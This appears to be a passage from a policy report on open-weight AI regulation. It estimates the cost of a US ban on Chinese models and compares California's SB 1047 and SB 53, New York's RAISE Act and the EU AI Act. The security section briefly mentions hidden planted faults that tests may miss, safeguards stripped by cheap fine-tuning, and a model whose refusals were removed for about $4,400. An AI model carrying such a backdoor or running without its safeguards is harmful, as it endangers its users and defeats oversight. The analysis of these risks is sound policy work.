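OpenRouter's customers are not typical, though. They chose a service that makes it easy to switch models, and in 2025 it carried less than 1% of the market. Another American platform, Vercel, routes requests from apps already in use. Huxiu's *DeepSeek涨价背后* (2026) reports that open models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens in June 2026 but took less than 4% of the spending. Token counts overstate how much cheap models matter to the companies paying for them. In the last full week of November 2026, a single DeepSeek model processed 100 trillion of the 252 trillion tokens on OpenRouter worldwide, according to etnet's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%*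 (2026).

Routing services also miss every model that a company runs on its own machines. The committees warned that their figures could therefore greatly understate use, and also looked at downloads. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But a company may download a model and never use it, or download it once and serve millions of customers with it.

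### What they pay

The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when companies access both through an interface. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief put the gap at up to 50 times for routine tasks. Those are the widest gaps; after weighting prices by use, Nagle and Yue found that closed models cost about six times as much as open ones in 2025.

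Part of the price gap comes from competition among hosts. Any company with enough computing power can host an open model. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 had 16 hosts on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold access to GPT-5. A newer DeepSeek model has more than 40 hosts, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. The committees add that Chinese developers run heavy losses, which state funds and subsidised computing help to cover.

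Uren points out that the committees did not estimate the cost of running an open model privately. A company that does so pays nothing for the weights but must pay for machines and staff to maintain them. The 30-fold figure therefore doesn't apply to Airbnb, the committees' clearest example of heavy use.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, reports that one version handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and that another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" by comparison.

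The food delivery company DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 running each of 25 families of Chinese models, which was its threshold for real use. It estimated that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost at once.

Anysphere makes Cursor, a coding tool. It built its main model, Composer 2, by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on code. The company told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk" but had set no date.

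Anysphere probably gained the most from openness itself. A low-priced closed model could handle much of Airbnb's customer service, but Anysphere needed weights it could retrain and sell as part of its own product. An agency that looked only at token prices would miss this difference.

### The case against relying on them

The committees compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small rural carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

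The committees have some evidence that Beijing wants American companies to depend on Chinese models. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about using cheap exports to bind foreign users. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

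The evidence that American companies are already dependent is weaker. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny, and DoorDash could switch most uses quickly. Because nobody can recall published weights, Airbnb could keep running Qwen even if Beijing ended open releases, though without new versions its model would gradually fall behind. DeepSeek raised prices on its own service in August 2026, but other hosts could undercut it with the same weights. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers had been predicting an end to Chinese open releases since January 2025 and that the releases kept coming.

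The committees make a stronger case when they argue that Chinese models are hard to trace. Developers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product, and the public learned which model Composer 2 was built on only after an outside developer identified it. This is a reason to require disclosure, which costs far less than a ban. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reports that the Trump administration has considered requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

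The committees' security evidence mixes two kinds of harm, one of which is harm to companies that use the models. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. The committees also warn of behaviour that ordinary tests may miss. Uren calls this claim "a bit handwavy" because any AI system may hide faults. That objection is incomplete, because a Chinese developer answers to a government that might want to plant a fault, and a carefully planted fault would leave little evidence. But companies can limit the damage. DoorDash said it treated all its models' output as untrusted and checked the model files for tampering.

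The other kind is harm from criminals. The committees cite GLM-5.3's hacking ability, a model whose refusals somebody had mostly removed for an estimated $4,400, and attacks on South Korean banks by an intruder who reportedly used a DeepSeek model. A rule on what American businesses may use would not prevent this, because attackers would keep downloading the same models.

The committees also report that US agencies accuse six leading Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, training their models on the outputs of American ones. If the accusation is right, American developers paid for some of the quality that American users now get cheaply, and they may invest less in future if they expect others to copy the results. In that case, the saving is not entirely a gain from China, but the size of this effect is unknown.

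### Valuing something free

A free product has no price for an agency to multiply by the number of users, so economists use indirect methods.

The **replacement cost** of something is what it would cost to make it again. In a 2024 working paper, the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated this cost for widely used open-source software. They measured the amount of code, converted it into working time with a standard engineering formula, and priced the time at programmers' wages. Writing all the software once would cost about $4.15 billion. If every company that used a piece of software had to write its own copy, the total would be $8.8 trillion.

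Those two figures differ by a factor of about 2,100. The smaller one doesn't reflect that thousands of companies share each program. The larger one is based on every company writing the same program separately, when in practice somebody would write it once and sell it to the rest. Similarly, repeating the $6 million of computing behind the Llama 2 series of AI models at a thousand companies would cost $6 billion, but almost all of them would buy access to a closed model instead.

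**What users would otherwise pay** is the price of the nearest substitute. Estimating it also takes care, because people change what they do when prices change. Huxiu describes a software developer in Dallas who spends about $700 a month on AI. About $500 goes to Claude and ChatGPT for planning and checking, and $200 goes to Chinese models that do about 90% of the tasks. If he sent every task to Claude and ChatGPT at his current price per task, his bill would be $5,000, which is $4,300 more than he pays now. A ban on the Chinese models would cost him far less than that, because he could send the routine tasks to a small closed model and would stop doing tasks that were no longer worth the money.

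**Savings from switching** are what users gain, or could gain, by moving to a cheaper product. Nagle and Yue looked for cases on OpenRouter in which customers had used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and better on standard tests, and calculated what those customers would have saved by switching. The savings would have been $104 million to $146 million for 2025, or 57% to 80% of all spending on the service.

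To extend this to the whole market, they used three estimates of its size, from $35.1 billion to $60.4 billion. This gave estimated savings of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion a year, with a preferred figure of $24.8 billion.

The $24.8 billion is money that users were not saving, though an opponent of regulation could easily quote it as the value of open models. A ban would take none of this money from users now, but it would stop them from saving it later. Some of the savings were also never really available. Customers may have stayed with closed models because switching takes work or because they distrusted foreign models, and the tests don't measure either factor.

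In a smaller calculation in the same paper, Nagle and Yue estimated that moving existing users of open models to closed ones would cost those users between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year. This is the useful estimate for assessing a restriction.

That range is surprisingly low. Open models accounted for about 4.2% of spending, which would be $1.5 billion of a $35.1 billion market. At average closed prices, the same tokens would cost about $9.4 billion, almost $8 billion more. The matched estimate is probably much lower because many users of open models could switch to small closed models, which cost much less than the average.

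### What a ban would cost in a year

Suppose the United States banned all its businesses from using Chinese open models. This would be much broader than what the committees recommended. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes the committees' proposal as a ban covering federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

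The estimate below starts from Nagle and Yue's smaller range. Every adjustment after the first row is an assumption, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

| Step | Multiply by | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly cost if all users of open models had moved to closed ones in 2025 | – | $0.35 billion | $1.23 billion |
| The market has tripled since 2025, and so has the share of open models | 9 | $3.15 billion | $11.07 billion |
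| Four fifths of open-model use is of Chinese models | 0.8 | $2.52 billion | $8.86 billion |
| Half of that use is by American businesses | 0.5 | $1.26 billion | $4.43 billion |
| Users avoid half of the loss by moving to other open models | 0.5 | $0.63 billion | $2.21 billion |

American users would lose roughly $0.6 billion to $2.2 billion a year. This estimate uses a tripled share from OpenRouter, whose customers are unusually willing to switch. If the share had grown by only half across the whole market, the loss would be $0.3 billion to $1.1 billion a year.

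The last row is a guess about the quality of the alternatives. Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab have published American open models, but the best one was tenth in the ranking that the committees consulted, behind six Chinese models. The committees' first recommendation is a national programme to build better American models. If it worked well enough for users to avoid 90% of the loss, a ban would cost them only $0.13 billion to $0.44 billion a year, not counting the programme's cost. That is a reason to improve the alternatives before imposing any restrictions.

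The committees' comparison gives a rough test of whether a ban would be worthwhile. Suppose it saved the country from later spending $5 billion to remove Chinese models, as it did with Huawei. The ban would then be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of needing such a programme were above 13% at the low estimate, or 44% at the high estimate. Both probabilities are hard to believe when DoorDash can replace most of its models almost immediately. However, successful sabotage could cost far more than $5 billion, which would justify a ban at a much lower probability.

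The narrower ban looks better on this test. If federal and sensitive systems account for a tenth of American use, the loss falls by nine tenths, to between $60 million and $220 million a year. The expected harm that the ban prevents would fall by less, because a hidden fault does more damage in a power grid than in a food delivery app.

### Where the estimate could be wrong

A ban on Chinese open models would cost American users more than it would cost the country. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Andrew Lohn (2026) described how free Chinese models undercut American AI services, which is a reason to expect American developers to gain from a ban. Suppose a task costs $1 with an open model and $6 with a closed one, and the closed developer spends $2 on running it. A company that still does the task after a ban loses $5, but $4 of that goes to the developer as profit, so the real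 cost to the economy is $1. Economists call the $4 a transfer, and under Circular A-4 agencies report it separately. If the task is worth only $3 to the company, the company stops doing it, and no one receives the $2 it used to gain.

Nagle and Yue's estimate is too low in some respects. They left out models that companies run privately or have fine-tuned, so their figures miss much of what Airbnb and Anysphere do. They also left out the value of ideas that spread from open models, which they thought might exceed the value they measured.

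People who have switched since 2025 may also be saving more per token than earlier users did. Some of them had probably been overpaying, and if so, part of the $24.8 billion has become real savings that a ban could eliminate.

The effect on closed-model prices could matter just as much. Webster notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now compete with cheaper models that customers can host themselves. If removing those models let closed developers raise prices by 1%, users in a $35.1 billion market would pay about $340 million more a year, almost as much as Nagle and Yue's low estimate for moving every open-model user. Most of that increase would again be a transfer to American developers.

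### Benefits without a price

Some of the benefits have no market price. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the same congressional commission, reports that Alibaba's Qwen family had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026. Many of these may have no users, and a few may matter a great deal. A ban would also remove the models researchers need to check the committees' warnings. Researchers were able to find insecure code in Chinese models because they had access to them. An agency could count the projects that depend on a model and ask their developers what they would do without it, which would at least show which projects have no substitute for the model.

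The value of privacy is slightly easier to estimate, because an agency could use the extra amount that hospitals or banks pay for private hosting as a minimum. A company can keep its data private while using a Chinese model if it runs the weights itself instead of using the developer's service. A data-security rule that restricts both DeepSeek's app and its weights would take away this protection.

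In the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the two chairmen recognised that companies use Chinese open models because they cost less and provide an alternative to other products. Prices reflect only part of this benefit, because being able to switch suppliers, which the NTIA also counted as a benefit, is valuable even in years when nobody needs to.

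Open models give other countries some independence from both Washington and Beijing. According to MIT Sloan, Nagle expects countries with little money to turn to them, and worries that American influence will shrink if the only good ones are Chinese. The independence is incomplete because a country that can run a model may still be unable to train the next one. In India, the AI company Sarvam had official backing to build a national model, and Constantin reports that it met a backlash in November 2026 when it began reselling DeepSeek's. Circular A-4 keeps effects on other countries out of the main total, so a ban could cost those countries a good deal without raising Washington's estimate of its cost.

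## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

Unlike a ban on Chinese models, which would burden open models on purpose, a general safety law can burden them by accident if it requires every developer to do something that only closed developers can do. In 2024 open developers said that California's Senate Bill 1047 did this. The bill mentioned the "open-source community" only to give it a board seat and a say in consultations. The AI Alliance, a coalition that favours open development, conceded in a letter opposing the bill that the legislation was "not targeting open source development specifically", according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

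State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

### What the bill required

As passed, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and the computing cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as many calculations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for the legislature's lower house. The bill would therefore have covered no open model that existed then.

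A developer who crossed the threshold would have had these duties:

1. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft, be able to carry out a "full shutdown", and publish a safety plan that explained how it would test the model and altered versions of it.
2. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards.
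3. It could not release the model at all if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause or materially enable a critical harm.
4. From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The Attorney General could sue for up to 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or up to $10 million and $30 million for a model whose training computation cost $100 million. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but a court could also award damages.

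The bill contained part of a marginal-risk test. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, much as the NTIA compared models with other technology. But other covered models did not count as "elsewhere", so a developer could not defend a release by pointing to an equally dangerous model already in circulation. This avoids the "boiling frog" problem but omits the NTIA's comparison with earlier open models. A draft from spring 2024 had a broader test, which counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The committee dropped it because the bill might not have applied to a robot that stabbed people, since its maker could have used a knife instead.

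### Shutdown and other people's copies

Developers cannot shut down copies of a model on other people's computers. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 1047's shutdown duty, together with liability for uses that developers could not control, would stop them from publishing weights. Lawmakers almost completely resolved the shutdown objection by limiting the duty in the final text to training and to copies that the developer controlled.

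Fine-tuned copies were harder to deal with. In the June version, whoever fine-tuned a model took over responsibility from the original developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations, nearly a third of the amount that made a model covered in the first place. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee that a model would stay safe after any fine-tuning below that threshold. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. By those figures, training GPT-4 took about 65 million times as many tokens as it takes to start changing a model's behaviour. The committee could only offer to let regulators change the threshold later.

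In August Wiener made further changes, which Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune a covered model would have no duties, and no agency could lower that figure. This protected nearly everyone who builds on open models, but not the company that published the weights, which gained more from two other changes. It now owed "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, instead of "reasonable assurance" that its model was safe. It was also responsible only for harm that its model had materially enabled, so it would not be responsible for harm an attacker could have caused just as easily without the model.

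Under a literal reading of the new wording, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither a new covered model nor a "derivative" of the original, even though cheap fine-tuning is how people remove safeguards. This was probably a drafting error, and open developers' safety plans would still have had to address modifications after training, including the removal of safeguards.

Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics* reported complaints that the bill would still stifle start-ups and open-source projects.

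The objection that remained after the amendments was to the ban on risky releases. A closed developer could have argued that filters and monitoring kept its model's risk reasonable, but an open developer would have had to show that its model was acceptably safe without safeguards, as OpenAI later tried to do for gpt-oss. A company that has spent $100 million on training can afford to test for this. The burden would have been serious if a powerful model failed the tests, because releasing it openly would have been unlawful even though a closed release might have been allowed. Supporters could fairly reply that the bill was meant to stop such releases.

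### What each side counted

Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a study of the bill's costs on the Chamber's website, concluded that substantial parts of California's AI industry would close or leave the state. It gave no figure for the loss, on the grounds that the industry was too young. Instead, it listed what was at stake, including $27.4 billion of investment in Bay Area AI start-ups in 2023 and a research sector with 111,259 jobs and $24 billion in wages. That sector covers all research in engineering and the physical and life sciences, so many of its jobs are unrelated to AI. The study also described a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32%, when it was 132%.

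The wage figure can still give a rough sense of scale. For illustration, if the bill had driven away 1% of that payroll, or $240 million a year, and none of those workers had found another job, it would have broken even by lowering the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.24 percentage points. The real cost to the country would have been much smaller, because most of the workers would have found jobs in other states.

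None of this measures the cost to open models. Encina Advisors mentioned them only when describing an attack that could bypass the safeguards of both open and closed models. According to Public Now, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill's penalties and its limits on open-source development would harm innovation across the country, but she did not estimate how much.

Supporters did not estimate the bill's benefits either. The committee described the possible harm as mass death or even human extinction, but it did not estimate how likely that was or how much the bill would reduce the risk. It called the duties "not onerous" because they applied only to very expensive models and resembled what leading developers said they already did.

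The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), a fiscal analysis of SB 53, the 2025 successor to SB 1047, covers only costs to the state budget, as such analyses are meant to. It lists about $2 million a year for the state's Department of Justice, $2.5 million to plan a public computing centre, and smaller items such as court time at about $1,000 an hour. It does not estimate costs to developers or to the people who build on their models.

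### The veto

In his veto message, which did not mention open models, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that a rule confined to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since small specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

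Newsom's alternatives would have affected open developers in opposite ways. Rules for high-risk settings would apply mainly to the hospital or bank using a model, which suits open developers because they do not control how their models are used. Such rules would do little about someone who privately retrains a model to help make a weapon. Extending the bill to small specialised models would have covered the universities and start-ups that the $100 million threshold exempted.

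Computing power is a poor guide to a model's danger, as the NTIA found with model size, and distillation makes it a worse one by moving abilities into models that need less training. The committee thought that a model below the bill's computing threshold might one day be dangerous, while one above it might turn out harmless. But before training starts, a developer knows how much computing power it will buy and not what the model will be able to do. An earlier draft of SB 1047 exempted models without hazardous abilities and asked developers to claim the exemption before they had trained the model. The Chamber called this a catch-22, and the committee deleted the provision.

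A sensible law would use computing power to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide which further rules apply. SB 1047 was closer to this than the veto message suggested, because its ban on releasing a model depended on the model's risk. Its flaw, if it had one, was requiring audits and shutdown plans based on model size alone.

### SB 53, New York and a proposed commission

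Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which draws on their report. The table compares the two bills, using the summary of SB 53 in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing | Over 10^26 calculations, at any cost |
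| Who has the full duties | Every covered developer | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow one that meets a standard of reasonable care | Publish and follow one, with no set standard |
| Risky releases | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Shutdown ability and outside audits | Compulsory | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
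| Highest civil penalty | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million |

Under SB 53, letting others modify or copy a model counts as deploying it, so the law covers the publication of weights. A developer below the revenue threshold has to publish a short report that includes details such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. It can put this information in the model card, the description that usually accompanies a model. Companies that only fine-tune another developer's model have no duties unless they use an enormous amount of computing themselves.

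SB 53 sets no minimum training cost, so more developers will cross its threshold as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a $100 million training run would cost $25 million after four. SB 1047 would have stopped covering such a run, but SB 53 would still require the short report. Starting in 2027, the state's technology department must advise lawmakers each year on whether to change the definitions.

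New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047 because it barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53, though with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. For a company that publishes weights, removing the ban matters far more than the shorter deadline.

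A ballot initiative proposed in California would have gone in the other direction. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described a state commission that could delay an increase in a company's AI capabilities, and penalties that included fines of up to 20% of the company's California revenue and prison terms for some wilful violations. In some cases the commission would have charged companies based on their research spending instead of their revenue, so a developer that gave its models away might have had to pay too. The office estimated that the initiative would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year and said its effect on companies' investment and on tax revenue was uncertain. It did not mention open models.

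### Whether disclosure is enough

Open developers had feared most of the SB 1047 provisions that SB 53 dropped. The provisions it kept could still be useful, because few open developers test their models properly, as Paskov and colleagues found. A large developer must now say publicly how it assesses catastrophic risks, and it can face a penalty for misleading the public about them. But SB 53 only requires a developer to explain what it does, so one with a weak plan could comply by describing that plan honestly.

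Two features make the law weaker for open models. The developer may publish its report on the same day as the weights, when it is too late to act on what the report reveals. Requiring the report a few weeks earlier would add little burden, and governments needed less time than that to test Kimi K3. Incident reporting also depends on the developer finding out about an incident, which is unlikely once the weights are public.

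Disclosure probably does not keep most of the safety gain of a strict rule, but it may still be the better choice because it costs so little. The strict rule in the first section's example prevents 40% of the risk due to openness and costs $1.05 billion a year. Suppose that a disclosure law prevents only 10% and costs $20 million a year. If a $100 billion disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the strict rule has a net cost of $850 million a year and the disclosure law has a net benefit of $30 million. The strict rule does better than the disclosure law only if the yearly chance is above about 6.9%, or about 0.7% for a disaster that costs $1 trillion, so a government that believes the chance is that high should not be satisfied with SB 53.

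Disclosure also produces information, which has some value in itself. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 quotes the warning from Bengio's panel that early action may prove unnecessary, while waiting for evidence may make mitigation impossible. Publishing test results at least makes evidence available sooner.

### Who should answer for later misuse

The economic argument for liability is that a developer who pays for harm has a reason to prevent it. Suppose that filtering dangerous material out of the training data costs $5 million and prevents an expected $20 million of harm to other people. A developer who never pays for the harm saves $5 million by skipping the filter. The Chamber wanted to hold malicious users liable, but such a user may be impossible to find and is unlikely to have enough money to cover the damage from a disaster. People downstream also can't filter the training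 data once the model has been trained.

An open developer collects very little of the benefit it creates. If publishing a model is worth $500 million to its users and $10 million to the developer, and causes an expected $50 million of harm, society gains $460 million. But a developer who had to pay for all the harm would lose $40 million, so it would keep the weights private. The seller of a closed model could cover the same $50 million by charging its customers.

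Liability based on reasonable care avoids much of this, since a developer who takes proper precautions is not liable even if harm follows. The final SB 1047 used that standard, as does ordinary negligence law, which the veto did not change. The bill would therefore have added less liability than some of its critics feared.

Open developers would still have trouble knowing which precautions are sufficient. SB 1047 would have required courts to consider how a developer's safety plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and the strongest models are mostly closed. If their developers' monitoring and account bans became the norm, a court might decide that publishing a powerful model was always careless. A legislature could prevent this by listing precautions that any developer can take and treating those who take them as careful. The list could include filtering data,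 testing a copy retrained for misuse, and giving outside testers early access. It would need regular updating, or developers would keep following it after the precautions had stopped working.

### The cliff near the frontier

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay, argues that exemptions for small models create a "regulatory cliff". In its account, developers have almost no duties until they cross the threshold, and then they face liability for what strangers do with their models, under standards drawn mainly from closed companies. The essay predicts that developers will keep their open models behind the frontier, leaving everyone else to rent the best AI from a few firms. It counts 140,000 published derivatives of Meta's Llama models, a sign of how much activity depends on one company's willingness to publish.

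Under SB 1047, one more calculation could trigger the audits, the shutdown plan and the ban on risky releases all at once. The jump is much smaller under SB 53, where crossing the computing threshold brings a short report and the heavier duties begin only at $500 million of revenue. How sharply obligations rise at a threshold depends on which duties the law attaches to it. A law without a threshold would impose its duties on every student who trains a model.

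The essay's examples are also weak evidence for its argument. OpenAI released gpt-oss, which was weaker than its best closed models, and Meta held back its largest Llama model, after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and before SB 53 became law, so a California threshold cannot have forced either decision. Fear of future laws may have contributed, though both companies also had commercial reasons. The essay's claim that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages has become harder to defend since August 2025, at least for hacking, because GLM-5.3 can now build working browser exploits.

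Its author would accept some compulsory safeguards if they proved necessary, including outside evaluation before release, sharing the findings with government testers, and a written justification for publishing the model. SB 53 does not require outside testing, only that large developers describe how they use outside evaluators.

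## The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excuses developers of open-source models from some of its paperwork. To qualify, a model must meet the EU's definition of "open-source" and must not count as a "systemic risk". California's SB 53, by contrast, places the same duties on developers of open and closed models.

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in 2021 as rules on uses of AI, strict for some, such as hiring, and light for most others. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), national governments and the European Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. That chapter contains the main exemption for open models.

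### What the exemption removes

The table uses the summary in the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Duty | Article | Most models | Open-source models | Systemic-risk models, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Document the model for companies that build on it | 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
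| Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | 55 | No | No | Yes |

The exemption spares developers only part of the work of complying. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights and describe its design and use, and that description is part of the documentation they would otherwise owe. They must still summarise their training data, which is probably the duty that worries them most because the summary can help copyright holders who want to sue.

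Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists other exemptions. The most important, Article 2(12), covers open-source AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them. It does not apply to systems that are prohibited, high-risk or subject to labelling duties. A hospital's diagnostic tool can therefore be regulated as high-risk even if every part of it is open-source.

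### Where the exemption ends

Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer calculations if it is as capable or as influential.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, and it may know this before training starts. The developer can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. Citing safeguards does not help this argument, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none.

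Officials judge "high-impact" against the best current models, so the threshold rises as models improve. An open model that trails the leaders by several months might avoid the extra duties even if its abilities would have triggered them a year earlier. The accepted level of risk could therefore rise gradually, as in the "boiling frog" problem.

Some of the extra duties also work better for closed models. Incident reporting is as weak for open models under the Act as it is under SB 53, and a developer can guard its weights against theft only until it publishes them. The Commission can order a developer to recall a model from the market, but the order can't bring back copies that people have already downloaded.

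### Which licences qualify

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how the Commission reads these rules. Courts don't have to follow them, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

To qualify for the exemption, a model's licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. It can require credit to the author, or require people to share altered versions on the same terms. It can also forbid seriously dangerous uses, if the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly single out particular groups. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires large companies to negotiate separately. Meta's Llama licences do not qualify because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and some of the newer Chinese licences would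 be excluded for the same reason.

The EU definition is strict about permissions but lenient about disclosure. It does not require developers to release training code or data, so many models that purists would call only open-weight can qualify.

Charging for the model ends the exemption, because lawmakers wanted to reward developers who share freely. The Commission counts several arrangements as charging:

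- free use for academics but paid use for businesses
- compulsory support contracts
- offering the model only on a website that charges users or shows them advertisements
- requiring personal data in return for access, unless the developer uses the data solely for security

A developer may still sell optional support or a premium version with extra tools, as long as the model itself stays free. A company with other income can work within this condition, but a small developer that depends on licence fees has to choose between the fees and the exemption.

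### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Act puts its duties on the "provider", usually whoever develops a model and releases it under their own name. A site that hosts a model someone else uploaded does not become its provider.

Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification changes the model significantly. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the test uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The Commission chose a relative test to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models. A new provider only has to document its own changes, but if the original posed a systemic risk, the new version does too.

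Like the fine-tuning thresholds in SB 1047, this test misses modifications that remove safeguards using little compute. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot foresee the effects of modifications that use more than a third of the original training compute. That implies that the developer should plan for smaller ones, although the guidelines do not state this explicitly.

Developers might want fine-tuners to report what they change. According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, a model could lose its open-source status if its licence required this.

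### Three companies and the tests

All the companies and figures here are invented. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of text.

If a French start-up trains a model with 3 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the training takes 6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^23, calculations. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 calculations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The start-up's model is therefore covered, though it is far below 10^25. If the start-up publishes the weights, design and instructions under a free licence, it needs only a copyright policy and a summary of its training content. If it charges business users, it must also write both sets of documentation. The maximum fine for a violation is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever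 is higher. For a company with €2 million in revenue, the maximum is €15 million, because 3% is only €60,000, but the actual fine could be much smaller.

If a large American developer trains an open model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the training takes 2.4 × 10^25 calculations, and the open licence no longer exempts the developer. It must notify the Commission, appoint an EU representative, write the documentation, and carry out all the systemic-risk duties, unless it can persuade the Commission that the model is not among the most advanced.

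A German company fine-tunes the American model on a billion tokens of legal text, which takes 1.2 × 10^21 calculations. The company would become a provider at 8 × 10^24 calculations, almost 6,700 times as many, so it has no duties for the model. If it sells the fine-tuned model as a tool for screening job applicants, however, it will have the separate duties for high-risk systems once those apply.

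The American developer might still qualify for the exemption with a smaller open model distilled from its large one. The Commission does not count the computing used to train the parent model, so the smaller model might fall well below 10^25 operations while keeping much of the parent's ability. The developer would have to count the computing it spent generating any unpublished training text. The Commission could still designate the smaller model as posing systemic risk, but somebody would first have to notice how capable it was.

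### The cost-benefit record

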